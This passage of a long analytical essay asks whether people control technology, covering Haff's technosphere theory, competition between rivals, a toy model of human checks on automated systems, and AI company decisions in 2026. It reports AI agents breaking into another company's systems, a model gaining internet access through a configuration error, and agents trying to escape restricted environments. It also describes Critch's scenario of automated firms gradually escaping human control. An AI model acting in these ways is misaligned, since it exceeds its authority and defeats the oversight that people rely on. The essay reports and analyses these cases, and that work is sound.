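To argue for the technosphere's autonomy, Haff draws on Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a limit on what any controller can achieve. Suppose that a controller faces *D* possible disturbances and has *R* possible responses, and that the same response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. Then the number of different outcomes, *O*, must satisfy

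*O* ≥ *D*/*R*.

The proof is that each response can produce a given outcome from at most one disturbance, so *R* responses can produce it from at most *R* disturbances. Covering all *D* disturbances therefore takes at least *D*/*R* outcomes. A dispatcher with three responses to twelve kinds of fault will get at least four different results. To keep the trains running normally after every kind of fault, the dispatcher needs twelve responses.

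Haff applies this law to the technosphere indirectly. The technosphere has kept running for many years although nobody understands how it works as a whole. He takes this to suggest that it has more kinds of behaviour than anyone trying to control it knows about or could regulate.

That may be right, but it doesn't show that people lack control over the things they care about. A driver controls a car without knowing what most of the molecules in the engine are doing, because only a few of the car's possible behaviours matter for getting home. The condition in Ashby's theorem often fails too. Stopping all the trains is a reasonable response to a fire, a flood or a person on the track, and leads to much the same outcome in each case.

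Controllers can also acquire more responses. A metro, for example, employs hundreds of staff and installs automatic signals. Ashby's book has a chapter on amplifying regulation in this way. *Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude*, a post on an Oregon State University blog, suggests that AI could help people grasp what is happening on a global scale, which no human brain could take in. But AI would add to people's control only if they could control the AI, and Ashby's law also applies to controlling AI.

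Haff warns that the technosphere "is not a giant version of a navy ship". Engineers design a ship so that its crew can operate it, whereas nobody designed the technosphere. This is a stronger argument than the one from numbers of behaviours. But no single sailor can control a warship either, and the crew manages it by dividing the work and following a chain of command. The ship is therefore a poor example for arguing from the limits of one person to the limits of people in general.

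### What organised groups can do

In January 2006 Stockholm began a seven-month trial of charging drivers to enter or leave the city centre. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. It rose most of the way back when the trial ended, and fell again after the charge became permanent in 2007. Voters, a city council and a parliament brought about these changes, even though the rule of impotence held for every resident throughout, since none of them could have done it alone.

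Donges, Lucht and colleagues, who study how societies and the planet's natural systems affect each other, make this central to their reply to Haff in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis* (2017). They argue that he compares an individual with a worldwide technology and leaves out everything in between. In their account, people influence governments, companies and other institutions, which influence technology. They call the institutions' share of this influence "macro-agency". Technology in turn affects what people want and what institutions can do. They therefore describe technology and society as coevolving, and propose modelling both as one network whose connections change along with the things they connect.

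Their examples of macro-agency are the worldwide ban on CFCs (refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer) and Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power. The CFC ban is the easier case because manufacturers found substitutes and refrigerators kept working. Germany gave up more when it closed its last three reactors in April 2023, during a European energy shortage. It had postponed the closure by only a few months, and it still had enough electricity afterwards.

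Haff's theory leaves some room for such cases. He accepts that people can influence the technosphere, but adds that it "will tend to resist attempts to compromise its function". It is hard to know what would compromise that function. Haff can explain any successful reform as compatible with it and any failed reform as one the technosphere resisted. To test the claim, someone would have to say in advance which reforms are impossible.

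Haff's definition causes a more basic problem. Because he puts governments and charities inside the technosphere, a parliament that closes a reactor is one part of the technosphere acting on another. No political success could then count as people controlling technology. Donges and colleagues separate social institutions from technological networks for this reason, although they admit that the boundary is often unclear. The case for the system picture needs evidence that nobody directs the system from outside, and Haff's definition doesn't provide it because it puts everybody inside from the start.

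Haff responded to part of the criticism in his 2023 entry. Donges and colleagues had pointed out that if he was right, efforts such as the United Nations' sustainable development goals would be futile. Haff answered that physical necessity determines which goals people can achieve. He is right that a theory can be discouraging and true, but his answer doesn't address the CFCs or the reactors.

Haff (2018) argues in *2.4 Breaking the Anthropocene Illusion* that institutions have agency beyond the purposes of the people who run them. This is plausible, since a committee can reach a decision that no member wanted. But it counts against his argument, because if institutions can do things that none of their members could do or even intended, that is a reason to expect them to steer technologies that no individual can.

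Some evidence cited by Donges and colleagues supports Haff's argument. The World3 model, made famous by *The Limits to Growth* (1972), calculates population, capital, farming, resources and pollution from fixed equations, with no planner choosing between futures. They report that it has reproduced actual resource use since the early 1970s remarkably well. If people were steering the world effectively, it would probably be harder to predict with such a model. But most of these quantities simply kept rising, so many other models would have matched them too. World3's best-known forecast, a collapse during this century, is a much harder test.

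The climate negotiations provide some evidence for both sides. The historian Paul Edwards, quoted on the blog Daily Planet, complains that twenty-six years of talks had produced a weak agreement, under which the world would warm by more than 3.5 degrees even if every country kept its promises. More recent United Nations projections on the same assumption are about a degree lower. Governments have apparently managed, with great effort, to change course a little, but far less than they said they would.

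### Survival as a purpose

In his later work Haff went beyond the six rules. His "rule of agency" states that every system has an intrinsic purpose, to ensure its own survival. He stresses that this requires neither consciousness nor intention. In the interview with Hörl he says, less cautiously, that the technosphere is trying to survive and does whatever is in its own best interests.

The best evidence that the technosphere has something like a purpose is repair. *Taking on the Technosphere*, a debate between Edwards and the historian Gabrielle Hecht in Technosphere Magazine, notes that when part of a power grid fails, many people and automatic devices quickly get it working again. The purposes of the repair crews and of the customers without power already explain why the grid comes back, even though it looks as if the grid were defending itself.

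Persistence alone is weak evidence of purpose. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but nobody thinks the wax melts in order to keep the flame burning. Biologists have better grounds for saying that a heart is for pumping blood. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, so hearts exist today because they pump blood. The technosphere has no ancestors or rivals, so selection cannot have shaped it as a whole for survival. Selection might favour some firms, states or machines over others, but a part that beats its rivals can damage the whole, as a cancer cell does.

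The system picture does not need this rule, because a network can have requirements without having a purpose. Talk of purpose also leads Haff to propose an odd compromise, in which people support rising energy use and the technosphere, in return, accepts sending more of that energy to medicine or to removing carbon from the air. The technosphere cannot agree to this, because it has no intentions. In practice, governments would decide where the energy goes, which is a form of steering.

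Donges and colleagues report that Haff also appeals to a principle from physics, maximum entropy production, to explain why the technosphere behaves as it does. Entropy production is roughly the rate at which a system turns concentrated energy into waste heat. According to the principle, a system with a steady energy supply and several possible arrangements will tend to settle into the one that produces entropy fastest.

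Its best-known success is in climate science. The tropics absorb more sunlight than the poles do, and winds and ocean currents carry some of the heat away. If *T* is the average temperature and Δ*T* is the temperature difference between the tropics and the poles, a heat flow *Q* produces entropy at a rate of about *Q*Δ*T*/*T*². The rate is zero when there is no flow, and also when the flow is large enough to even out the temperatures. If each extra unit of flow reduces the difference by the same amount, the rate is highest when the flow has halved the difference that would exist without it. In 1975 the physicist Garth Paltridge used a principle of this kind to calculate roughly the right pattern of temperatures for the Earth.

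However, physicists have no generally accepted proof of the principle, and its predictions depend on which constraints the modeller includes. The simple climate version ignores how fast a planet rotates, although rotation strongly affects how winds carry heat. For the technosphere, the constraints would include fuel prices, the number of engineers and the law. Changing the law would therefore change the maximum, so the principle gives no reason to think that people can't steer the technosphere.

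The principle does not appear in Haff's 2023 entry. He argues there that when energy is abundant, a system has more ways to increase its consumption than to hold it at a fixed level. That is true, but the system also has many ways to reduce its consumption, and we can learn little from counting the ways unless we know how likely each one is.

### The people missing from the description

The rule of impotence applies only to most people, so it matters who the exceptions are. In the 1950s New York built the Cross Bronx Expressway through East Tremont, a working-class neighbourhood. About 1,500 families along a single mile of the route lost their homes despite their protests. Robert Moses, the official behind that road, also planned an expressway across lower Manhattan. Residents there had better access to newspapers and politicians, and in the 1960s they got it cancelled. A theory that refers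 only to "humans" and "the technosphere" cannot describe the difference between these two groups, which faced the same technology and the same official.

Pieper (2024), in *Technology as a Strategy of the Human?*, asks whether worldwide technology is a strategy of humanity towards nature or a strategy of some humans over others. If it is the second, calling technology autonomous protects the people who benefit from it. Donges and colleagues describe a case where this could easily happen. The owners of fossil-fuel plants want to recover their investments, which a rapid switch to renewable energy would make worthless. Resistance to the switch that seems, from a distance, to come from the technosphere may come from these owners.

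Haff gave a partial answer when a reader of his 2018 post compared his ideas with Marx's. He replied that he was deliberately avoiding any commitment to a particular kind of economy. At his level of description, capitalism and socialism did not differ, and he took no initial position on workers and bosses. He added that Marx had tackled the harder problem of how a system develops over time, while his own account was more like a snapshot.

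Haff leaves out who is in charge and what changes over time. This is a reasonable starting point, since an engineer can work out the load on a bridge without knowing who owns it. But an analysis with these omissions can't support his conclusion that people do not control the technosphere, because control depends on who can change what over time.

The objection also has limits. Moses could put a motorway through the Bronx, but he could not have made New York work without lorries. The director of the nurse's metro can close a station, but can't stop the trains for a month and keep the job. Someone can have a lot of power over other people within a system and very little over the system itself. Haff's critics are right that his theory hides power over other people, but they would still have to show that anyone has power over the system.

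### If the technosphere fails

Mendes accepts that humanity cannot leave the technosphere and asks what happens if it breaks down. Mendes argues that its possible failure is an existential risk because so many people depend on it and its waste keeps accumulating. In this scenario, unlike the one in Butler's letter, people suffer because the system that dominates them stops working.

Mendes miscalculates the scale of the waste. New York produces about 20 million tons of waste a year, and Mendes projects that thirty such cities would produce more than a trillion. Thirty times 20 million is 600 million, so the projection is more than a thousand times too high. Waste is still a serious problem, but this figure doesn't show that it threatens the species. A collapse could kill billions of people and still not be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, if the survivors rebuilt within a few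 centuries. Mendes would need to explain why they couldn't, for instance because earlier generations had used up the easily reached coal and ores.

Haff's account of how the technosphere could fail centres on energy. He thinks human well-being requires ever more of it, both to improve people's lives and to protect them against pandemics, asteroids and climate change. But no system can keep increasing its energy use forever, and he expects faster growth to bring harmful side effects, such as new pathogens and cyber weapons, more quickly than people can adapt to them. Eventually people would be unable to do the work the technosphere depends on, and it would fall apart.

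A rough calculation supports Haff's claim that growth in energy use has a limit. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year from 20 terawatts, it would equal all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, about 120,000 terawatts, in roughly 440 years. Growth would have to stop well before then. His claim that well-being requires more and more energy is less well supported. Britain used over a quarter less primary energy in 2023 than in 2005, yet life expectancy there rose slightly. Part of the fall in energy use comes from importing goods that other countries use energy to make, and world consumption is still rising. Even so, the British figures give some reason to doubt that rising energy use is physically necessary for well-being.

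Mendes concludes that humans created the problem and only humans can solve it. Haff ends his 2023 entry by urging people to work out new arrangements with technology that could last. Neither says who would do this. Under the rule of impotence the nurse can't, so governments and other organised groups would have to. They could succeed only if they have more control over technology than Haff usually allows.

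## Competition, and whether people can still refuse a technology

Governments and other organised groups can change a technology even where Haff's rule of impotence holds for each of their members, but most of them have rivals. Stockholm could charge drivers to enter the city without giving any rival a military advantage, whereas a country that gave up steel or computers would soon be at risk from its neighbours. If rivals regularly defeat or outgrow groups that refuse a technology, people could have to meet the technology's requirements even when they don't want to, including the people in charge.

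### How rivalry limits a free choice

Dafoe's remark that competition pushes everyone through the door that technology opens summarizes "military-economic adaptationism", a theory he published in 2015. In this theory, groups start by choosing freely. One may reject a technology for religious reasons, while another adopts it out of curiosity. If the technology makes groups richer or better at fighting, those that reject it lose land, customers or people to those that adopt it, unless they change their minds in time. After several rounds of this selection, most of the surviving groups use the technology, whatever they originally thought of it.

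Suppose that a dozen small rival states could each build railways for moving troops. Ten build them, and two refuse because they want to keep their valleys quiet. Fifty years later, a neighbour has annexed one of the two, and the other is building railways. Each government made its own decision, but someone who knew only that the states were rivals could have predicted railways nearly everywhere.

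The winners aren't free to give up a technology either. A state that won a war because of its railways can't tear them up while its neighbours keep theirs. Rivalry could therefore explain why even ministers and generals give in to technology, a step that the case for the system picture leaves unstated.

However, this mechanism works only if rivals can take something essential from the group. The technology must also bring a large advantage soon enough to matter, and the group must have no easier way to offset it, such as relying on a strong ally or a mountain range. Finally, the rivals must be unable to make and enforce an agreement. Dafoe intends the theory mainly to explain long-run trends, so it leaves details open. For example, the shape of bicycles did not decide wars, so cyclists could settle it among themselves.

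Dafoe also does not conclude that steering technology is hopeless. On his website, he describes his work on AI as a search for "levers for avoiding the risks".

In *Technological Change and the International System*, the political scientists Milner and Solstad used about two hundred years of data to study whether competition between countries speeds up the adoption of technology. They argue that leaders do more to speed up adoption when they fear attack or coercion by other countries. When a few states hold most of the world's power, the rest have less reason to compete, so adoption should be slower. They found that countries did adopt technologies faster when power was more evenly spread. This finding supports the argument across many technologies, not just a few famous ones. But all countries share the same global balance of power at any given time, so the data contain far fewer independent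 cases than the number of countries suggests. New technology can also spread power, as industrialisation did when Germany and the United States caught up with Britain, and that would produce some of the same pattern.

### Momentum

Large systems can be hard to refuse even without a rival. Thomas Hughes, the historian of electricity on whom Dafoe draws, called this *momentum*. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) explains that, for Hughes, a mature system includes companies, government agencies, professional societies and engineering schools as well as machines, and that all of them tend to keep it going in its existing direction. People have trained for it, borrowed money for it and built careers on it.

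One of Hughes's early examples began with the ammonia plants that Bosch had built. After the First World War, the German chemical industry had a lot of high-pressure equipment and many people who knew how to use it, so it went on to make methanol, and then petrol from coal. This petrol cost far more than petrol from imported oil, so in 1933 IG Farben, which by then owned the plants, made an agreement with the new Nazi government that guaranteed its price. Hardly anyone who worked on fertiliser in 1913 could have wanted or foreseen this.

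Momentum can protect an old system from a better one, because, as Sovacool and colleagues note, managers often try to keep out new technologies that would disrupt their own. Momentum therefore gives no general reason to expect the most competitive technology to win. But it helps explain why people who could once have refused a system find it difficult later, when many more of them have something to lose.

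London's electricity supply, part of the British case that Dafoe took from Hughes, shows how long people can resist a technology in its early stages. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, compares it with Chicago's. In the early twentieth century Chicago had a single system with a few large power stations and low costs. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, using ten different frequencies, and a Londoner might use one kind of electricity at home and another at the office. British engineers were as good as American ones, but since 1882 Parliament had passed laws that kept suppliers within local government boundaries, many of which, the engineers complained, came from the medieval church. The local governments wanted to be able to regulate the suppliers or buy them.

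Parliament and the local authorities kept electrical systems small for 44 years, until the 1926 law that set up the national grid. As a result, electricity was expensive and people used little of it. Britain's rivals were building larger systems, but Britain still fought and won a world war with its small ones. Evidently a rich country could refuse larger systems despite competition, at least for a few decades. In the American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes concludes, more hopefully, that technology is "quite tamable". But London did eventually give up its small systems, and nobody has since proposed going back to ten frequencies.

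Mature systems can also decline. Sovacool and colleagues discuss British coal and the electric streetcars of American cities, two enormous systems that lost most of their business. But passengers left the streetcars mainly for cars and buses, and Britain replaced coal largely with gas and later wind. People still needed transport and electricity. The decline of one network is good evidence that its momentum was limited, but it is little help in judging whether people can do without such networks.

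### Companies that serve one another

In Dafoe's theory, people still make the decisions, even if their choices are narrow. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a future in which machines take over those decisions, using the story of a "production web" in his post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021).

The scenario begins with software that advises managers. The advice is good, so managers let the software direct their staff, and companies that don't fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, can make deals faster than people can follow. They trade more and more with one another, until they can operate without anything from other companies. They replace their remaining workers, on generous terms, and sell people plenty of cheap goods. A regulator who looks for harm to consumers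 finds none. By the time people realise that the companies no longer serve them, they are too dependent on the companies to shut them down. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out. The earlier stages resemble what other researchers call gradual disempowerment.

In Critch's second version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, which might otherwise switch to digital currencies, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or become insignificant. All three versions end the same way, which Critch compares to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Anyone can be at the front, and if one of them wanders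 off, the others carry on and that person catches up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one person away.

The comparison makes it clearer why removing one company or one executive might change nothing. But Critch wrote strong competition into all three versions, so they can't show how strong competition really is. They make it plausible that, if it is that strong, it hardly matters who automates first.

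The story also doesn't account for the shareholders. If each company's software faithfully served its owners, it would presumably spend some of the company's enormous output on keeping them alive. Critch has replied that every board would let its software act faster and with less supervision to keep up with the others, even though all the boards would rather slow down together. This reply is coherent, and it attributes the disaster to a failure to reach an agreement. But feeding eight billion people would be a small expense for an economy as rich as the one in the story, so a company that paid its share might hardly fall behind. Critch accepts that the expense would be tiny in the long run, but thinks that ignoring human values could bring a decisive advantage early on. The remaining disagreement is about how far such a company would fall behind, and for how long.

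### Two blocs and a human check

An example with invented numbers shows how much a small disadvantage can matter. Two blocs of countries each start out producing 100 units a year, and both use automated systems to run most of their industry. One bloc requires people to review important decisions before the systems carry them out. These reviews slow things down, so its economy grows by 1 per cent a year, while the other bloc's grows by 3 per cent.

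After *t* years, the unchecked bloc's economy is *r* = (1.03/1.01)^*t* times as large as the checked bloc's, and its share of the total is *r*/(1 + *r*). After 50 years, the unchecked bloc produces 438 units and the checked bloc 164, so the unchecked bloc has 73 per cent of the total. After 100 years it has 88 per cent. Its share grows even though neither bloc attacks the other and nobody in the checked bloc changes their mind about the check.

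The checked bloc can be outgrown without being defeated, though. If populations stay the same, its people are 64 per cent richer after 50 years than at the start. Britain's share of world output has fallen a long way since 1870, yet the British are much better off now. The checked bloc is in trouble only if its rival uses the extra wealth to coerce it, or if its own citizens see that wealth and vote to drop the check. Both are quite likely over a century, but slower growth alone does not guarantee either.

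The result also depends on nothing else changing. Here are three changes that would be enough to reverse it:

| Arrangement | Unchecked bloc's share after 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 73% | 88% |
| A treaty makes both blocs keep the check | 50% | 50% |
| A tax cuts the unchecked bloc's growth to 0.5% a year | 44% | 38% |
| A disaster that the check would prevent halves the unchecked bloc's output every 25 years | 40% | 31% |

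Under the treaty, both blocs grow by 1 per cent a year, so their combined output after 50 years is 329 units instead of 603. Cheating would be tempting, but the gains would come slowly. If one bloc dropped the check undetected for five years, its share would rise only from 50 to 52 per cent. If the technology added 20 percentage points to growth instead of 2, its share would reach 71 per cent in the same five years, so inspectors would have to detect cheating sooner.

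The tax has to apply to the unchecked bloc's products, for example when it sells them abroad. If a government taxed only its own companies for skipping the check, they would keep the check, but the other bloc would be unaffected. The tax in the table is also unusually powerful. A tariff mostly makes a country poorer once, and would lower its growth year after year only if it kept discouraging investment or the spread of ideas.

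Human checks can benefit a bloc without any agreement if they make its systems more reliable. If an accident halves the unchecked bloc's output more often than about once in 35 years, and the check would have prevented it, the checked bloc comes out ahead on average. But the timing of accidents is unpredictable. If the chance is 1 in 25 each year, the unchecked bloc still has a 36 per cent chance of getting through the first 25 years without one. By then it would have 62 per cent of the total, and its leaders would probably think human checks were a mistake. The gain also disappears if the accident hurts both blocs equally, as a pandemic from a laboratory might, because the checked bloc then has the disadvantage of the check and still suffers the disaster.

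### Guns, refrigerants and embryos

Japan's reported rejection of guns is the best-known case of a society refusing a technology, and also the most disputed. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long series of civil wars, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. The Tokugawa family defeated its last major rivals in 1615 and ruled until the 1860s. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin wrote that Japan's rulers then restricted gunmaking and the warrior class returned to the sword. He took this as proof that a society can choose to go backwards.

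Later historians disagreed. Lords kept guns in their castles, and David Howell, in a 2009 article on firearms in Tokugawa society, described how common guns were in villages, where farmers used them against animals that ate their crops. On this evidence, the Japanese never gave up the gun. However, they largely stopped improving it and kept making matchlocks while European armies moved to better designs.

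Either way, the government that restricted guns had no serious rival at home, and the sea and strict limits on foreign trade kept others away. This lasted for about 240 years. American warships arrived in 1853, and by the civil war of 1868 both sides were buying modern foreign rifles. If Perrin is right, people refused a powerful weapon until somebody threatened them. His critics see a case of slower development without rivals. Dafoe's theory fits both versions, and in neither did people refuse a useful weapon while under threat.

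The Montreal Protocol of 1987 comes closer to an example of competitors refusing a technology. Governments agreed to phase out ozone-damaging CFCs, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. CFC manufacturers competed worldwide, so a country that acted alone might have lost business. The Protocol dealt with this much as the treaty and tax do in the two-bloc example. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that didn't join, which made staying out expensive, and richer members paid poorer ones to switch. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, came to support international limits, partly because it expected to profit from substitutes.

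In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Measurements pointed to eastern China as a major source, the authorities there took action, and emissions fell back within about two years. The agreement among rivals to ban CFCs has therefore held for nearly four decades, despite cheating. The case was easy in important respects, because no army depended on CFCs and substitutes let people refuse the chemicals without losing their benefits. The tool picture explains this well, but the system picture can accommodate it too, since nobody questioned the food industry's need for refrigeration.

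People give up more when human germline editing is limited, because there is often no exact substitute. Such editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that the child can pass on to descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. A 2020 survey of 96 countries with relevant policies found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, a few of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it.

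This refusal has lasted so far, but there has been little competitive pressure to abandon it. A government that wanted healthier or cleverer citizens would have to wait about twenty years for the first edited children to grow up, and it couldn't be confident of the result. Parents who want to avoid passing on a serious inherited disease can usually screen embryos instead. If editing became safe and one country seemed to be gaining from it, other countries would be under more pressure to lift their prohibitions. Investors are already interested, and in 2025 a San Francisco start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to research editing.

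Biological weapons are a harder test, because the Cold War rivalry was so intense. The United States gave up its programme in 1969 and signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union signed too, but secretly built up the largest programme in the world, which Russia admitted in 1992. The United States kept to its decision through two decades of Soviet cheating and did not lose the Cold War. But germs are hard to aim and slow to act, and the United States could safely give them up because it already had nuclear weapons, which were more reliable.

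In all of these cases, people refused the technology where it brought little competitive advantage, where they had no rivals, or where they could get the same benefit another way. Dafoe's conditions would lead us to expect roughly this pattern, but we would also expect it if people simply gave up things they could spare. To separate the two explanations, we need a case in which a technology quickly brings large advantages, rivals are strong, and at least some of the people in charge would like to slow the technology down.

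### AI companies in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes almost exactly that situation. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the short statement in July 2026, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. It warns that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. It describes companies and countries as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of setting the pace deliberately.

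Their statement is some of the best evidence that even people with more influence over AI than almost anyone else feel unable to slow down alone. But they have an interest in believing that competition leaves them no choice, since they are well paid and were still building the models when they made the statement.

Anthropic's change of policy in February is stronger evidence, because the company gave up an existing commitment. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over them. In Dafoe's terms, a group dropped a restraint because its rivals hadn't adopted it. The tool picture offers a simpler explanation, that executives with a valuable business preferred to keep growing and used competition as a respectable justification. The two explanations could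 be told apart if all the main rivals agreed to the original promise, because Anthropic should then restore it if competition was the real obstacle.

OpenAI did stop work several times. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how teams of AI agents then tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, after a pause of 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

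The eleven-day pause showed that a company can stop training and will do so even when this puts it at some disadvantage, but it was too short to show that the company could stay stopped. Power stations also shut down for repairs so that they can run again. An engineer who saw people as dependent parts of a technological system would have expected a pause like this one, with training resuming once the fault was fixed. The repair may also have been incomplete. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, and in October they said they had not verified the company's fixes.

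The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra lasted longer. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the model to the public in October because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI therefore refused a finished product while competing with other companies. But releasing a model that exceeds its authority could also have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and lost customers, and it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. The decision looks more like the reliability gain in the two-bloc example than a sacrifice, and it suggests that competition can sometimes give companies a reason to be cautious.

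How often it does so will depend on how customers and governments treat failures. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), the former homeland security official Nick Reese suggests judging AI companies as we judge airlines, by whether they are on time and haven't crashed. An airline with a poor safety record loses passengers and may lose its licence, so safety checks help airlines compete. Reese complains that people tolerate significant failures from AI. As long as they do, a careful company pays for its safety checks and gets little of the benefit.

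On 12 September the heads of the leading AI companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts endorsements from the four biggest AI laboratories within nine hours. Although the companies shared this aim, Huamani and Chan list obstacles to a rule that would bind them all, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would wait beyond this year while it worked on safety. The White House didn't want the United States to lose its lead over China, and later that month Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

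The government's refusal can support either picture. Trump chose to oppose a slowdown, and a different president might have chosen otherwise. But his administration's stated reason is competition with China, which his successor would also face. We would learn more if China credibly offered to slow down on the same terms. If a president still refused, competition with China could no longer explain the decision, and it would reflect the president's own preferences or those of his supporters.

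Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no security incident had forced it to. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* also describes a new 14-day wait after the company trains any model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model to help make future models more capable. Amodei wanted to slow the process by which AI systems help build better ones. The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far such systems may exceed human intelligence, and for common standards so that companies that take more time over safety don't lose out to faster ones.

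Anthropic's voluntary delay, nine months after it abandoned its unconditional promise, is real but limited evidence for the tool picture. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic had also raised 81.3 billion dollars from its share sale eleven days before the announcement, so it could afford a six-week delay better than most companies. But it moved dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety work, with more than a hundred other employees to follow, and that may set it back more than the delay does. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January. An extension after a competitor had released a better model would be much stronger evidence that people can hold back under pressure.

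Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. He wants federal law to require risk assessments before each new training run, outside testing, and a regulator with the power to block a dangerous release. The government has so far chosen a milder approach, a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors that Trump and six technology companies signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they set on 3 December. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. None of these steps requires a company to train models more slowly.

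A law of the kind Amodei wants could remove much of the pressure that American companies put on one another, as the Montreal Protocol did for makers of refrigerants, but not the pressure from China. That would require an agreement that the American and Chinese governments could each verify. Because AI can improve a great deal within a year, inspectors would have far less time to catch violations than they had with CFCs.

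## When separate things become one evolving individual

Rival companies can push one another into using a technology, but they remain separate and can all stop if they agree to. Some competing organisms lost that option when they became parts of something larger that reproduces as a whole. Biologists call this change a *transition in individuality*. The ancestors of the mitochondria in our cells went through one roughly two billion years ago, and a few biologists now ask whether people could go through another with AI.

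### What natural selection requires

For natural selection to occur, the members of a population must differ from one another (variation), their offspring must resemble them (heredity), and some of the differences must affect how many offspring they leave (differential reproduction). On soot-blackened trees, for example, birds find pale moths more easily than dark ones. Dark moths therefore leave more offspring, which are mostly dark too, and the population darkens over the generations. If a moth's colour had nothing to do with its parents' colour, birds could eat pale moths every year and the next generation would look the same as the last.

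Anything that belongs to such a population is an evolutionary individual. A moth is one, and so is a honeybee colony, because colonies differ, found new colonies and resemble the ones they came from. The bees in the colony are also individuals, as are the cells in each bee. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) compares this nesting to Russian dolls. An evolutionary individual doesn't need a mind. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) treats as a further question whether a composite, meaning a human and a technology considered as one candidate unit, would also be a single thinking individual.

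A trait can be beneficial at one level and harmful at another. A cell that divides without restraint outgrows its neighbours for a time, but the resulting tumour may kill the body. Biologists therefore look for several signs that a transition is complete. The parts divide the labour, as liver and nerve cells do, and cannot survive apart. The whole suppresses conflict among them, for instance through immune cells that destroy many early tumours. The parts also reproduce through the whole. Liver cells divide, but only eggs and sperm contribute to the next generation. The staff of a power grid divide their labour and depend on one another, but the grid has no offspring, and the staff have their children independently of it.

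### How a bacterium became a mitochondrion

In a *fraternal* transition, close relatives stay together, as cells did when the first animals evolved. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, so the eggs or sperm pass on copies of a skin cell's genes even though the skin cell itself has no lasting descendants. In an *egalitarian* transition, different kinds of partners join. Each could gain by exploiting the other, so the union lasts only if something ties their reproduction together. Despite the name, the partners need not end up equal.

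Animals, plants and fungi consist of complex cells, which keep most of their DNA in a nucleus. These cells descend from a merger between two simpler organisms, an archaeon and a bacterium. In an essay for the magazine Max Planck Research, Rainey (2023) describes a loose association that probably went through a long period of conflict before the bacterium ended up inside the archaeon, which had either engulfed it or failed to keep it out. From then on, the two replicated as one. A host with useful bacteria left more descendants, and so did the bacteria inside it.

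The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies most of the cell's usable energy. Free-living bacteria typically have thousands of genes, but human mitochondria have kept only 37. More than a thousand of the proteins they use come from genes in the nucleus, some of which moved there from the bacterium. A mitochondrion still copies its own DNA and divides, but it depends on the nucleus for almost everything it needs to do so.

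Even after two billion years together, mitochondria and their host cells still conflict where their genes are passed on differently. Most plants pass on their mitochondria through seeds but not through pollen, so making pollen does not spread mitochondrial genes. In some species, mitochondrial genes that stop the plant from making pollen have spread, and nuclear genes that restore pollen production have then evolved.

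### Selection within groups and between them

A part that holds back for the good of the whole usually does worse than a neighbour that doesn't. Such restraint can still spread if groups with more of it do better than groups with less. In 1972 the American theorist George Price published an equation that separates these two effects.

In this example with invented numbers, two groups have 100 people each. Some people are *compliers*, who follow their group's rules even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and everyone benefits from living among them. A person's fitness, meaning the average number of offspring, is 1 plus the share of compliers in the group, minus 0.2 if the person is a complier. For simplicity, each child has one parent, behaves as that parent did and stays in the same group.

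| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
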